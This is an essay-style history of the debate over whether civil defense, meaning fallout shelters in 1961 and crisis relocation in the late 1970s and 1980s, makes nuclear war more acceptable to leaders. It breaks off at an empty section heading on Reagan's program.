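# Whether survival planning makes catastrophe more acceptable to leaders

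## What is the charge against survival planning?

Survival planning is any preparation meant to reduce the harm of a catastrophe once it happens, such as building shelters, evacuating cities, storing food or working out how to restart an economy. Critics say it can also make the catastrophe more likely. In the simplest version of the charge, a leader who believes most citizens would live through a war may accept a greater chance of war. If so, a shelter program could lead to more deaths overall, even if it would save lives in any given war.

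The argument developed in debates over nuclear weapons, but it can apply to any disaster that leaders have some power to avoid, including one caused by advanced AI. Americans argued about it most in the early 1960s, when President John F. Kennedy promoted fallout shelters (spaces that shield people from radioactive dust), and again in the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration planned to move city dwellers to the countryside if war seemed near. Yet in 1984 the country still had only a rudimentary system of protection, according to *American Civil Defense 1945–1984* (Blanchard, 1986), a history by a planner at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

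### Terms

Prevention means measures that make a catastrophe less likely to happen. The main one against nuclear war has been deterrence, which is preventing an attack by threatening a response that the attacker would find unacceptable. Deterrence depends on fear of the outcome. In *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which did research for Congress, thought it reasonable to suppose that two things help to deter: the extreme uncertainty about the effects of a nuclear attack, and the certainty that even the smallest likely consequences would be enormous. The charge is that a survival plan might weaken the fear that holds leaders back if it makes the consequences look smaller or easier to predict.

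Civil defense means government programs to protect civilians and restore society in wartime. *President Reagan's Civil Defense Program* (Center for Defense Information, 1982) reprints the Defense Department's definition, which covers limiting the effects of an attack on civilians, dealing with the immediate emergency, and repairing vital utilities. These all happen after an attack has begun, but the dispute is over whether civil defense also changes the chance of an attack.

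Two ideas from outside military affairs help explain how survival planning might make catastrophe more acceptable to leaders. Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. A driver with full damage cover on a rental car may squeeze into a parking space he would avoid in his own car, because the rental company will pay for any scratch. Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk when better protected, whoever bears the loss. A driver with anti-lock brakes may follow the car ahead more closely, even though a crash would still hurt him.

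### Four claims that often run together

Objections to survival planning usually contain some mixture of these:

- Leaders take more risk.
- The public tolerates riskier policy.
- An adversary reads the preparations as a sign of a coming attack.
- Money and attention leave prevention.

Any one of them could be true while the others were false, and they call for different evidence.

The claim about leaders is the main one, since leaders decide whether to attack, back down or hold out in a crisis. Weinstein (1983), in *The Strategic Implications of Civil Defense*, a paper for the US Army War College, sets out the reasoning as American analysts applied it to Moscow. Soviet shelters and evacuation plans might limit Soviet deaths to the low tens of millions and protect enough industry for a recovery. Soviet leaders might then see nuclear war as less destructive, fear it less, and be more inclined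 to strike first in a crisis. Weinstein doubted that the Soviet program would work well enough for this. Opponents of American civil defense made the same argument about Washington, so people who disagreed about nearly everything else in nuclear policy shared the view that protection might embolden a government they distrusted.

The claim about the public is that people who expect to survive will consent to threats, weapons and confrontations that would otherwise alarm them. The Center for Defense Information, a group critical of high military spending, accused the Reagan administration of wanting to lessen Americans' horror of nuclear war by preparing them to live through it. Alicia Sanders-Zakre of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons made a similar point in an Associated Press report, *Sales of nuclear bunkers are soaring right now* (Mendoza, 2024), calling private bunkers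 a tool for psychologically enduring the possibility of nuclear war. The same report contains a good reason to doubt the claim. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, said that American leaders stopped talking about shelters decades ago because the subject makes people feel vulnerable. If Lair is right, a shelter campaign may frighten the public more than it soothes them.

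The claim about adversaries is that survival planning could provoke an attack even if it made no one at home bolder. If a cautious government began evacuating its cities purely to save people, the other side might conclude that an attack was coming and strike first. In *New Civil Defense Program* (1961), the House Committee on Government Operations reported that some opponents of shelters thought a shelter program could make the Soviet Union "trigger happy". The committee strongly favored civil defense and thought weakness the greater danger, but it granted that it could not rule out such possibilities. OTA likewise warned that an evacuation could increase the perceived threat of war and destabilize a crisis. The danger would depend mostly on timing, since an adversary could infer little about an imminent attack from a shelter that had stood for ten years.

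The most ordinary of the four claims is that survival planning takes money and attention away from prevention. Critics told Mendoza that people who plan to live through a nuclear blast are not attending to the need to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. James McGovern, a Massachusetts congressman, said that the country should put its resources and energy into a weapons freeze instead. The American record gives little support to the claim about money, though the effect on attention is harder to measure. The Center for Defense Information counted $2.6 billion of civil defense spending between 1950 and 1982, or roughly $80 million a year, and it is hard to see what preventive effort so small a sum displaced.

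None of the four claims requires the protection to work. The House committee noted that opponents feared confidence in survival "whether false or true", and for the claim about leaders a false belief would be worse, because the leader would take the extra risk and the citizens would die anyway. Critics have often called shelters both useless and dangerous, which is consistent if leaders overrate the shelters but not if they know the shelters are useless. OTA wrote in 1979 that nobody thought the United States had an effective civil defense. If that was also true of presidents and their advisers, civil defense gave them very little reason to take more risks.

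### Who is protected, and who bears the loss

Moral hazard in the strict sense can arise when a leader is better protected than the people he governs. OTA cited a 1978 estimate by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) that the Soviet Union probably had enough blast shelter, in hardened command posts, for virtually all of its leadership, about 110,000 people. The CIA estimated that blast-resistant shelters could hold a minimum of 10 to 20 percent of the urban population, including essential workers. In the CIA's worst case, an attack would kill or injure well over 100 million people, but many leaders would survive.

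The United States has made similar arrangements. In *The Mineshaft Gap*, Lewis, who studies nuclear proliferation, describes the underground sites that both countries maintain so that their governments can keep working during a nuclear war. They include Raven Rock in Pennsylvania, which serves as an alternative Pentagon, and two bunkers under Moscow that, by an American intelligence estimate, could hold 10,000 people. Lewis thinks the sites are absurd and argues that deterrence does not need a government to outlive its people. Defenders of such sites reply that if an enemy could end all resistance by killing a few hundred officials, it would have a reason to try.

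Foreigners are even further removed from the decision, with no vote, no place in the shelters and often no part in the conflict. McGovern told Mendoza that nuclear war would be catastrophic for the entire world, including those who took no part in it. Even a generous national shelter program would not reduce the losses abroad.

Public shelters affect a leader's incentives differently from his own bunker. A bunker reduces the leader's own loss but not the citizens', so if he then takes more risk, that is moral hazard. A public fallout shelter does nothing for a leader who already has a bunker. It can embolden him only if he expects it to reduce deaths and he cares how many citizens die, or at least fears ruling a country without them. That is closer to risk compensation. The familiar picture of a callous ruler safe underground is therefore an argument against bunkers for officials, but a weak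 one against public shelters.

A bunker may also save a leader's life but not his family, his capital or his power. Weinstein argued that a nuclear exchange would very likely end the Soviet Union's standing as a superpower, and might end Russian control of the Soviet state. Leaders who valued those things had a great deal to lose even if they all survived. But moral hazard requires only that others bear part of the loss, and in a nuclear war they would bear most of it.

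### The advocates' reply

Advocates of civil defense answer that war may come despite deterrence, and that a government then owes its people protection. Kennedy made this case in a May 1961 message to Congress, which the House committee's report summarizes. He argued that deterrence depends on rational calculation by rational men, so it cannot guarantee against an irrational attack, a miscalculation or an accident, and that civil defense is a kind of insurance against these. Kennedy (1962), in *Letter to the Chairmen of the Senate and House Appropriations Committees*, called it an "inescapable responsibility" of the federal government to take practical measures to minimize loss of life in a nuclear attack.

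Kennedy's comparison with insurance is a little awkward, because insurance is the textbook example of moral hazard. But he chose his cases well. A faulty radar or a mad officer could start a war regardless of how many people were expected to survive, so the charge applies less to protection against accidents. It still applies somewhat, because leaders choose how far to push a crisis, and accidents and miscalculations are more likely during one.

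Weinstein's more modest version of the reply defends evacuation plans without assuming that war would be tolerable. Few people, he wrote, believed that civil defense could make nuclear war winnable or less horrific. He argued that Americans would flee the cities in a severe crisis whatever the government did, and that it was the government's job to limit the chaos with some planning.

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn put the case most bluntly to the House committee: 20 million dead is better than 40 million dead. This is hard to deny if the chance of war stays fixed, but the critics dispute that it does. Suppose a program cuts the deaths in a war from 40 million to 20 million. If the chance of war is 1 percent, expected deaths fall from 400,000 to 200,000. If the program also raises that chance to 2 percent, expected deaths return to 400,000 and the program saves no lives on average. Any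 smaller increase leaves a net gain. So where the protection is good, the critics must show a large effect on leaders. If a program saved only one life in twenty, a relative increase of just over 5 percent in the chance of war would cancel the benefit.

Some advocates go further and say that civil defense makes war less likely. OTA's report says some observers argue that American civil defense promotes deterrence by making American retaliation more credible and reducing any Soviet advantage in destruction. It says others argue that a vigorous program would lead people to think of nuclear war as "survivable" instead of "unthinkable", which would increase the risk of war. During the Reagan years, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, took the first view in *The New Case for Civil Defense*. It argued that a gap between Soviet and American protection might persuade the Kremlin that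 it could strike and survive, whereas similar levels of protection on both sides would be stabilizing.

Advocates say civil defense makes American retaliation more credible, presumably because a president with less to lose would be readier to carry out the threat. Critics say almost the same thing, but the two sides disagree about what happens next. Advocates expect the adversary to see the president's greater readiness and back away, so that nobody has to act on it, while critics expect it to lead to riskier decisions. Kennedy's insurance argument falls outside this dispute, and he told Congress that civil defense could not deter an attack.

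### What would count as evidence

OTA did not choose between the two positions. At the end of its chapter on civil defense, it listed questions it had made no effort to answer, including how civil defense would affect peacetime diplomacy and stability in a crisis.

Answering the question would require a case in which a leader's belief that protection would work, at least in part, led him to make a riskier choice than he otherwise would have.

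Much of the evidence people offer does not show that survival planning led leaders to make riskier decisions. In September 1974, as Drell recounts in *Limited Nuclear War*, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger gave senators an estimate of about 800,000 civilian deaths from a Soviet attack on American missile silos. The estimate assumed extensive civil defense, and Schlesinger used it to argue that limited nuclear attacks were plausible. The assumption about shelters clearly affected how he talked about war, but it does not follow that he or anyone else made a riskier decision because of it.

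The existence of a large program proves even less. A government that already expects war, or already means to take risks, has good reason to build shelters, so shelters and aggression could occur together without the shelters causing the aggression. Motives are also hard to judge from outside. The CIA study that OTA cited found several for the Soviet program, including a tradition of homeland defense, a wish to convince adversaries that they could not win, and a wish to save people. Yet Soviet planners kept concentrating industry in giant plants, one of which made about a fifth of the country's motor vehicles, and OTA reported that some people took this as a sign that policymakers thought nuclear war very unlikely. OTA added that no outsider knew how Soviet leaders rated their own civil defense.

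The comparison is the hardest part, since nobody can run a crisis twice. The best substitute would be a record of a leader weighing the same options before and after learning how many people would survive. Historians can also compare similar crises in which the level of protection differed, though other things will have differed too. Experimenters can assign protection at random and see who takes more risk, but their subjects are rarely heads of government and the wars are hypothetical. Evidence against the charge has the same weakness. A leader who chose the cautious course after hearing that most citizens would survive might have been even more cautious if the estimate had been worse.

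## Why did fallout shelters provoke the charge in 1961?

In the summer of 1961, Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev was threatening to sign a treaty with East Germany that would end Western rights in West Berlin. The city lay 110 miles inside East Germany, and the United States and its allies had promised to defend it. President Kennedy responded on television on July 25 with his *Report on the Berlin Crisis* (1961). He asked Congress for a larger army, more ships and planes, and $207 million for civil defense, about 6 percent of the new defense money he wanted.

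The shelter plan was modest. Officials would look for space in existing basements, corridors and interior rooms, mark it, and stock it with food, water and first-aid kits. Realtime1960s' *President Kennedy's Civil Defense Goals Announced* gives their first goal as space for a quarter of the population, with five days of rations. But Kennedy also promised to let every citizen know what he could do "without delay" to protect his family, and many people took this as advice to dig their own shelters. Walter Karp's history in American Heritage, *When Bunkers Last In The Backyard Bloom'd*, reports that a Chicago housewife told a reporter the talk of bomb shelters had scared her most.

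The columnist Walter Lippmann, who wanted a long-range shelter program, blamed Kennedy's July speech for all the uproar that followed. He wrote that Kennedy had coolly described shelters as a long-range program in May, but in July made them sound like an emergency measure against a six-month ultimatum. His explanation is persuasive, because a president who asks for shelters during a confrontation invites the suspicion that he is preparing to fight.

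Civil defense had opponents before 1961. *The Atomic American* (Robey, 2017) describes New York mothers who took their children to the parks during the 1960 air raid drill and refused to take cover. That year, Robert Meyner, the governor of New Jersey, accused civil defense leaders of "fostering a cruel deception on the American people". After Kennedy's speech, hundreds of university professors joined the opposition.

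### What a fallout shelter could do

A nuclear bomb that explodes near the ground throws up radioactive dust, which can settle far beyond the area the blast destroys. Thick concrete or earth stops most of the radiation, so a family well away from the targets could survive by staying underground until the radiation weakened. The government expected this to take two weeks or less, though Time reported in early 1962 that many scientists thought one to three months was more realistic.

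A fallout shelter gave much less protection against blast and fire than against fallout, and Soviet bombs were getting bigger. The government's free booklet on shelters assumed 5-megaton bombs, each with the force of 5 million tons of TNT. Gerard Piel, the publisher of *Scientific American*, considered a 50-megaton bomb, the size of one the Soviet Union tested that autumn. The Harvard Crimson's *The Illusion of Civil Defence* (1961) quotes his estimate that the blast would have a radius of about 13 miles and the fires a radius of 50. By those figures, the fires would cover about fifteen times as much ground as the blast, and people in basement shelters across most of the burning area could suffocate or burn. A bomb that exploded high in the air would also produce little fallout for a shelter to keep out.

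The value of a shelter depended on what the Soviet Union attacked. The Federation of American Scientists (1961), which atomic scientists had founded after the Second World War, expected a modest fallout shelter program to reduce civilian losses substantially if the Soviet Union struck only American military forces, but appreciably less if it also bombed cities. Its council expected the benefit to shrink as Soviet forces grew, and thought that with an intense effort the Soviet Union could double its forces in about a year and multiply them by ten in two or three.

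Real shelters were often worse than the designs. One civil defense official described inspecting thirty home shelters and finding that twenty-seven did not meet the minimum requirements for fallout protection.

### What the critics claimed

Some critics said only that shelters would fail, which does not imply that shelters make war more likely. Seymour Melman, a professor of industrial engineering at Columbia, told Time that the fallout shelter program "cannot protect—period". Piel called fallout shelters a hoax on public opinion. Eight physicists at the University of Iowa disputed a claim by Willard Libby, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, that 90 to 95 percent of Americans could survive an attack with proper protection. They pointed out that he had assumed one kind of attack, and not the most probable one.

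About 200 professors in the Boston area published an open letter to Kennedy against fallout shelter plans in November 1961, and almost 200 from Cleveland followed with their own. The Harvard Crimson, in *Professors Denounce Plans for Shelters* (1961), reported that four groups of letter writers agreed that shelters create "a false sense of security", which raises the chance of nuclear war. The Cleveland professors added that really effective shelters would take the country's entire capital investment. A hundred members of the Princeton faculty wrote that false security might make Americans readier "to go to the brink if we think survival is possible" and less likely to look hard for ways to ease the tension. Their "we" could mean the president or the public, and each reading would need different evidence.

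The Federation's council analyzed the effect on leaders more fully than the letter writers did. It reasoned that American leaders would start a nuclear war only by mistake or under extreme provocation, and that the amount of provocation needed would probably depend on how catastrophic they expected the war to be. A program that substantially reduced the damage was therefore likely to "lower the provocation threshold", which might make war more likely. But the council gave two reasons to expect a small effect. No foreseeable shelter program would make nuclear war look like something to undertake lightly, so the threshold would not fall very far. And if the Soviet Union knew the threshold had fallen, it would presumably take more care to avoid provocations such as an attack on Berlin.

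The council also described a way in which shelters might prevent a war. If American officers received ambiguous evidence of a Soviet attack, they would want to strike Soviet forces at once to blunt it. Waiting to make sure would be less dangerous if the population had some protection, so a false alarm would be less likely to start a war. The council thought it much more important to protect the missiles and bombers. Still, its example shows that protection can make a leader more willing to wait as well as more willing to take risks.

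The Federation recommended neither adopting nor rejecting a shelter program. It suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union might agree to do without intensive and expensive civil defense, and thought inspectors could check such an agreement fairly easily.

Other critics were more worried about the public. A Peace Research Institute conference, whose participants included the sociologist David Riesman, concluded that civil defense could make Americans hostile to any negotiation with communist states. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Conference Calls Shelter Program Possible Peril to Democratic Nation*, the participants thought people would take a call for shelters to mean that an enemy was about to kill them. They also expected builders, suppliers and trained shelter managers to gain a stake in the program and obstruct disarmament.

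The conference feared that shelters would make people feel threatened, which is nearly the reverse of the professors' fear that shelters would make people feel safe. Either feeling might harden policy, though in different ways, and frightened people may also demand peace. The Federation acknowledged this, saying that a realistic view of the danger could strengthen public support for drastic political action to prevent war. In the summer of 1961, at least, alarm was much easier to find than complacency.

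### If shelters are useless, why would they tempt anyone?

Arthur Waskow, a writer and former congressional assistant, made the most sweeping attack. In *Civil defense*, a pamphlet for a Quaker peace organization, Waskow (1961) argued that shelters would save nobody for long and would lead to war. He predicted that any nuclear war would spread from military bases to cities as commanders lost contact with their governments. People would emerge from the shelters to find no clean water, little food, no working transport and no undamaged region to send help. He estimated that no Americans would be alive on the first anniversary of the war. Few other critics went so far, and the Federation's council did not.

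Eight teachers at Columbia, Hofstra and Amherst also wrote of "the near-impossibility of survival" in a February 1962 pamphlet, according to Realtime1960s' *Specialists Cast Doubt on National Shelter Program*. One of them, Otto Klineberg, still called shelters dangerous, arguing that they weaken the will to find a peaceful solution and may convince an adversary that Americans are preparing for war.

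Critics such as Waskow argued that even if civil defense could not prevent national destruction, widespread false confidence in it among the public and in the government might push a future administration into a more belligerent stance.

The critics disagreed about who held the false belief that shelters would protect people. Hagan (1961), in *When the Holocaust Comes*, said that officials knew what real protection would require and had chosen the cheap alternative of convincing people that they were sheltered when they were not. If Hagan was right, the officials were not deceived, and false confidence could affect a president's decisions only through pressure from a deceived public. The sociologist Dennis Wrong (1962) suggested that policymakers might come to believe in civil defense themselves. He doubted that many people, even among top policymakers, could go on coolly regarding it as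 a mere show of firmness for the Russians.

Wrong's suggestion is plausible, since governments sometimes believe their own publicity. But neither he nor Waskow pointed to an official who had taken a risk over Berlin because he trusted shelters. The critics' campaign also worked against the danger they described. By the end of 1961 newspapers had carried detailed arguments that fallout shelters would burn, run out of air or be too few, so a president would have found it hard to stay falsely confident in them.

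### The case for shelters

Supporters of shelters had famous scientists too. Libby, who had served on the Atomic Energy Commission, published his estimate of 90 to 95 percent survival in a series of articles for the Associated Press. He also announced that he had built a shelter behind his house in Los Angeles for thirty dollars. A brush fire later damaged it, which delighted opponents who had accused him of neglecting the danger of fire. But evidence that Libby was too optimistic did not prove shelters worthless, since even a much lower survival rate would have meant tens of millions of lives.

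Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, had wanted since 1959 to require every homeowner in the state to build a shelter. He withdrew the plan in 1960 after fierce criticism but revived it after Kennedy's speech, calling a shelter in every home "essential to national defense and individual survival". The state legislature eventually passed a $100 million program for shelters in schools. The best argument for compulsion, and perhaps Rockefeller's own, was that fallout would drift over the whole state, so protection could not depend on which families were rich or prudent. Many New Yorkers, however, saw only the high cost.

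In December 1961 Steuart Pittman, the assistant secretary of defense in charge of civil defense, began a $93 million national survey to find usable shelter space in existing buildings. Two months later he predicted that the shelter program would protect substantially all Americans within five years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fear of Fallout* (2014). Pittman also said that building shelters gave Americans an opportunity "to demonstrate their will to face up to thermonuclear war". This remark was useful to critics because it gave shelters a purpose beyond insurance, which was to show that Americans were willing to face nuclear war.

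Professors were also divided. At Princeton, 120 faculty members, led by the university's president, Robert Goheen, signed a letter in favor of shelters. The opposing letter had drawn fewer signatures, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Shelters Cause Split In Princeton Faculty*. Goheen's group argued that protection might decide whether enough skilled people survived to keep the country going or the survivors had to surrender. A Harvard committee rejected blast shelters but thought a "modest" fallout program worthwhile, which was close to what Kennedy had proposed.

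Time also favored shelters. It dismissed both the fear that they would provoke the enemy and the hope that they would deter him, and said the important point was that they could save lives.

### Kahn's argument about threats

Herman Kahn welcomed the effect that the critics feared. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he distinguished between deterring a direct attack on the United States and Type II deterrence, which meant deterring extreme provocations elsewhere, such as an invasion of Western Europe.

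An American threat to retaliate for a direct attack is fairly easy to believe, because by then the country has little left to lose. A president's threat to start a nuclear war over Berlin is harder to believe, because the Soviet Union could answer by destroying American cities. Soviet leaders might reasonably expect him to give way. But if civil defense measures such as evacuation and shelters cut American losses from a retaliatory strike, he would have less to fear from carrying out the threat. Soviet leaders would know this and be less likely to test him.

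Waskow, who rejected this reasoning, described what it would involve. After a Soviet invasion, the United States would issue an ultimatum and, more than a day before the expected exchange, evacuate people from the cities to huge underground shelters able to withstand blast and fire. If the Soviet Union did not withdraw, American forces would strike its military bases first and then a series of its cities as punishment. For a minor provocation, they might strike only one or two cities. Waskow estimated that the shelters would cost at least several hundred billion dollars. A fallout-only program for everyone would have cost about $20 billion, and Kennedy's request in July was about 1 percent of that.

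Kahn and his critics therefore agreed on a good deal. The Federation's provocation threshold and Kahn's credible threat describe the same change in a leader, and the Federation's council, like Kahn, thought the opponent would probably respond with caution.

Waskow expected the opponent to take the evacuation as a warning and attack while people were still on the road. Plans to destroy the other side's weapons made this worse, since whoever struck first would do much better. He preferred what he called a stable deterrent, in which each country could retaliate after any attack and neither protected its people. Both governments would then know that war meant national destruction. This arrangement holds whole populations hostage, which is a terrible thing to choose deliberately, though Waskow thought they were hostages already.

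Wrong found a different fault in the plan. He wrote that the United States wanted the Russians to think its responses were unpredictable, but seemed able to do this only by actually making them unpredictable. A contributor to Partisan Review (1962) conceded that willingness to fight a nuclear war might be the best way to prevent one, but argued that this willingness feeds on the "debatable idea that recovery, or even victory, is possible", and gave Kahn's elaborate calculations of casualties as an example.

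Supporters of shelters who accept Kahn's argument that civil defense makes American threats more credible cannot also say that it has no effect on what American leaders are willing to do. Kennedy's comparison of shelters to insurance made no claim about threats, but his July speech blurred the difference between the two arguments by putting shelters in the same program as the troops for Berlin.

The threat works only if the opponent also believes that shelters would protect people. In early 1962 the Soviet defense minister, Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, called them "nothing but coffins and tombs prepared in advance". He may have been bluffing, but a few basements marked as shelters gave him little reason to think that an American president had become more willing to risk war. Both Kahn's hopes and Waskow's fears applied to a program far larger than the one Kennedy had requested.

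### Why the program shrank

For a few months the public seemed eager. Civil defense offices gave out 22 million copies of a government guide to home shelters, and hundreds of companies went into the shelter business. Congress readily approved the $207 million. On October 5 Kennedy told Americans that protection from fallout was within reach of anyone "willing to face the facts and act".

Very few people built home shelters. In Cook County, Illinois, which had 3.5 million people, only 19 had applied for a permit to build one by mid-November. A year after the speech, only 3,500 Americans had asked the Federal Housing Administration for a shelter loan. Nobody knows how many shelters were built, partly because many owners hid them from the neighbors. One estimate for 1965 is 200,000, or about one for every 266 households.

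Karp attributes much of the collapse to conscience. In August 1961 a hardware dealer in Austin, Texas, told reporters that he had put four rifles in his shelter to keep the neighbors out. The following month Father L. C. McHugh, a Jesuit and former ethics teacher, defended the right to use violence at the shelter door. Angus Dun, the Episcopal bishop of Washington, called this "utterly immoral", and clergy of many denominations agreed. Building a shelter had become shameful, and contractors reported that nearly all their customers now insisted on secrecy.

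The moral quarrel hurt the case for backyard shelters, but it came too late to explain most of the failure to build them. Rockefeller, the Eisenhower administration and several large magazines had promoted home shelters for years, yet the country had only about 1,500 when Kennedy took office. In Elk Grove Village, Illinois, the whole town was determined to build in August, but three months later no one had built a shelter because the crawl spaces were too low and the water table was too high. Price was an obstacle almost everywhere. Officials said that a family could build a basic shelter for $150, but prefabricated ones cost about $2,000 on average, at a time when a typical American house was worth $11,900. Other people thought they would die in the first few minutes of an attack anyway.

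The government soon turned from family shelters to community ones, where no owner would have to keep neighbors out by force. Kennedy asked for $700 million for the 1963 fiscal year and aimed eventually to create 180 million shelter spaces. The largest item was a $460 million subsidy to help schools, hospitals and other nonprofit organizations build shelters. Albert Thomas of Texas, who had a record of blocking civil defense money, chaired one of the two congressional subcommittees that were to examine the request.

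In July 1962 Kennedy was still waiting. Realtime1960s' *President Kennedy Pushes Fallout Shelters* quotes him telling reporters, "When the skies are clear, no one is interested." Lyndon Johnson, who succeeded him in 1963, did not press Congress to pass the subsidy, and interest faded further as the United States and the Soviet Union began to reach arms control agreements. Air & Space Forces Magazine names lack of public interest as the main cause of the decline. That seems right if lack of interest includes people who had thought about shelters and decided they were too expensive or would not work.

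Little evidence suggests that the charge about emboldened leaders decided the outcome. Many professors accepted it, but householders who explained why they had not built a shelter talked about money, damp, neighbors and the likelihood of dying anyway.

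## Why did the charge return in the early 1980s?

By the mid-1970s the United States had very little civil defense left. The government spent less than $100 million a year on it, enough for a minimal staff and a few pilot plans. The argument over it came back because the Defense Department had changed its ideas about how a nuclear war might go.

For most of the previous decade, American policy had rested on mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side would attack because each could destroy the other's society in return. In January 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger announced that the United States would develop missiles accurate enough to destroy military targets with smaller warheads. His department began to discuss a limited nuclear war, in which the two sides would strike each other's missile silos and bases but spare most cities. A speaker at a congressional hearing in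 the mid-1970s said some strategists thought the new policy would make leaders quicker to use nuclear weapons, while others thought it would deter war better.

A war is more likely to stay limited if leaders on both sides still have a great deal to save after the first strikes. Civil defense therefore mattered more to the new policy than to the old one. In its annual report for 1974, the Defense Department justified civil defense largely as a way to help with peacetime disasters. Two years later, it presented civil defense as necessary for fighting a limited war.

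### How forecasts made limited war look tolerable

*Civil defense in limited war* (Broyles, Wigner and Drell, 1976) is a debate in Physics Today over whether this was wise. Arthur Broyles and Eugene Wigner, physicists at Florida and Princeton, wanted a large civil defense program. Sidney Drell, deputy director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, opposed one, and he began by criticizing Schlesinger's estimate that a Soviet attack on American missile silos would kill about 800,000 people.

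The Pentagon had assumed that 35 percent of Americans would spend thirty days in public shelters that kept out at least 98 percent of the radiation. Another 20 percent would use home basements, and everyone else would stay in ordinary houses, which let in about a third of the radiation. It had also assumed that the Soviet Union would attack each silo with a single one-megaton airburst, which produces little fallout. Drell saw no military value in such an attack, because he calculated that it would destroy well under half of the 1,054 silos and leave the United States able to retaliate with everything else it had.

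After the Senate asked for a review, the Pentagon ran the numbers again for other attacks. Drell set the results beside the damage to the silos:

| Attack on each silo | Silos destroyed | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One 1-megaton air burst | Under 50% | 0.8 million |
| One 1-megaton ground burst | Under 50% | 3.0 million |
| Two 550-kiloton bursts, one in the air and one on the ground | 42% | 5.6 million |
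| Two 3-megaton bursts | 80% | 18.3 million |

The Pentagon made its shelter assumptions 25 percent worse for the two heaviest attacks, but most of the increase in forecast deaths came from the weapons. So the low forecast depended on good shelters and, even more, on an enemy who chose an ineffective attack. Schlesinger did mention the shelter condition in his annual report, writing that deaths could stay "well under 1 million" if people used shelters properly. But he had built his case for limited war on the low number, and people remember a number more easily than its conditions.

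Drell wanted the widest possible gap between nuclear and conventional war, and he warned against civil defense programs that understated the casualties of a nuclear war. He still supported the existing efforts to mark and stock shelters, as insurance against accidents. But he objected to mass evacuation plans with drills, which he thought an opponent could mistake for preparation to strike first. He added that the government could get Americans to take part in the drills only by frightening them about war.

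Broyles and Wigner answered with government estimates of a much heavier attack, in which the Soviet Union aimed two-thirds of its destructive force at civilian targets. It would kill 45 percent of Americans as things stood. Evacuation plans costing about $500 million would cut that to 11 percent, and $35 billion of shelters would cut it to 5.5 percent. They also thought the lack of protection weakened American threats. The population was so exposed, they wrote, that "it is doubtful we would accept the casualties" of taking part in any stage of a nuclear war.

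Critics of civil defense welcomed that reluctance. Broyles and Wigner thought the reluctance left a president open to threats from a Soviet government that had made elaborate plans to evacuate its own cities. They asked why Drell found American evacuation plans alarming but never mentioned the Soviet ones. Drell replied that he knew of no evidence that the Soviet Union had ever rehearsed a mass evacuation.

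### Carter's directive

Officials in the Carter administration had the same disagreement. In a 1978 memo, *PRC Meeting on Civil Defense*, Huntington briefed the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, on a study that set out three views of how civil defense affects policy. Some officials held that a government unable to protect its people would hesitate to act in a crisis. Others held that civil defense was too weak to affect anyone's decisions. A third group made the critics' charge and thought the danger came from policymakers' illusion that they could limit the destruction.

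According to the study, the third view depends on a large gap between what civil defense can do and what policymakers believe it can do. The study added that unrealistic claims about civil defense might harm stability more than a program itself would. If so, a president might be safer with a modest evacuation plan described honestly than with no plan and an official who greatly overestimates what one could achieve.

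Samuel Huntington, a political scientist on the National Security Council staff, favored a program that would give Americans and Soviet citizens roughly the same survival rate. He estimated that evacuation planning would add about 55 million initial survivors in a major war in the mid-1980s, for about $900 million more over five years. He expected the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to object that the survivors would envy the dead, and replied that this was for the survivors to decide.

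President Carter signed Presidential Directive 41 (PD-41) on September 29, 1978. In a draft from that August, the National Security Council had said civil defense should help more people and leaders survive, as a basis for recovery. It should also contribute to the strategic balance and make it harder for the Soviet Union to coerce the United States in a crisis. The drafters wanted neither side to appear much better protected than the other. The final directive kept nuclear weapons as the main deterrent.

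Later accounts overstated PD-41's commitment to civil defense. The Heritage Foundation wrote in 1984 that Carter had declared civil defense a substantial part of the strategic balance and had called for a $2 billion program. But in *Civil Defense Program Funding*, Brzezinski told Carter that the president had approved a rationale and no particular sum. According to another White House memo, later published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, PD-41 makes civil defense part of the balance "even if only a small part". Brzezinski also wrote that no evacuation plan would work smoothly and that planning could only reduce the chaos when people fled on their own.

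### Crisis relocation, step by step

Crisis relocation was the plan to evacuate likely targets before an attack. It replaced fallout shelters in cities as the center of American civil defense, mainly because it seemed likely to save far more people for little money.

*The Last Picture Show* (Zuckerman, 1982) describes the whole plan. As a crisis grew, local officials would hand out leaflets, give newspapers fifteen ready-made articles and ask television stations to show a 27-minute film on protection. FEMA, which ran the program, preferred to let local stations decide when to show the film, because the Soviet Union might take a request from Washington for a national broadcast as a sign that the United States was preparing for war.

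The president could then order an evacuation, most likely after learning that the Soviet Union had begun to empty its own cities. About 150 million people would leave some 400 risk areas for about 2,000 host areas, mostly small towns at least 50 miles away. Smaller places would need around three days and large cities at least a week. A prototype plan for New York sorted residents by ZIP code, license plate and birthday, so that one group would leave at once by the George Washington Bridge while another waited twelve hours to use the Lincoln Tunnel. In Plattsburgh, New York, near an Air Force base, FEMA printed the instructions in the phone book. Residents were to leave pets behind and bring tools, toilet paper, credit cards and their wills.

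In the host towns, people would sleep in schools and churches and pile earth against the walls to keep out radiation. Those without a suitable building would dig their own shelters. Key workers would commute back to the empty cities for twelve-hour shifts to keep essential industries running. If missiles came, everyone would take cover for days or weeks. If diplomacy succeeded, the governor would issue a prepared announcement that it was safe to go home.

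FEMA expected 80 percent of Americans to survive a major attack after an evacuation, compared with 40 percent without one. The higher figure depended on favorable assumptions about how the Soviet Union would attack. The Center for Defense Information pointed out that an attack during the evacuation could kill more people than if everyone had stayed at home, and that host towns would be short of supplies if the attack came several weeks later. FEMA also assumed that the Soviet Union would attack only once and would spare nuclear power plants.

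The administration said it needed the plan so that Soviet leaders could not intimidate the United States by evacuating first. The Center answered that the president could respond to a Soviet evacuation by sending more submarines to sea and putting more bombers on alert. That seems a better way to resist intimidation than evacuating 150 million people, though it would not protect them if war came anyway.

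### What Reagan added

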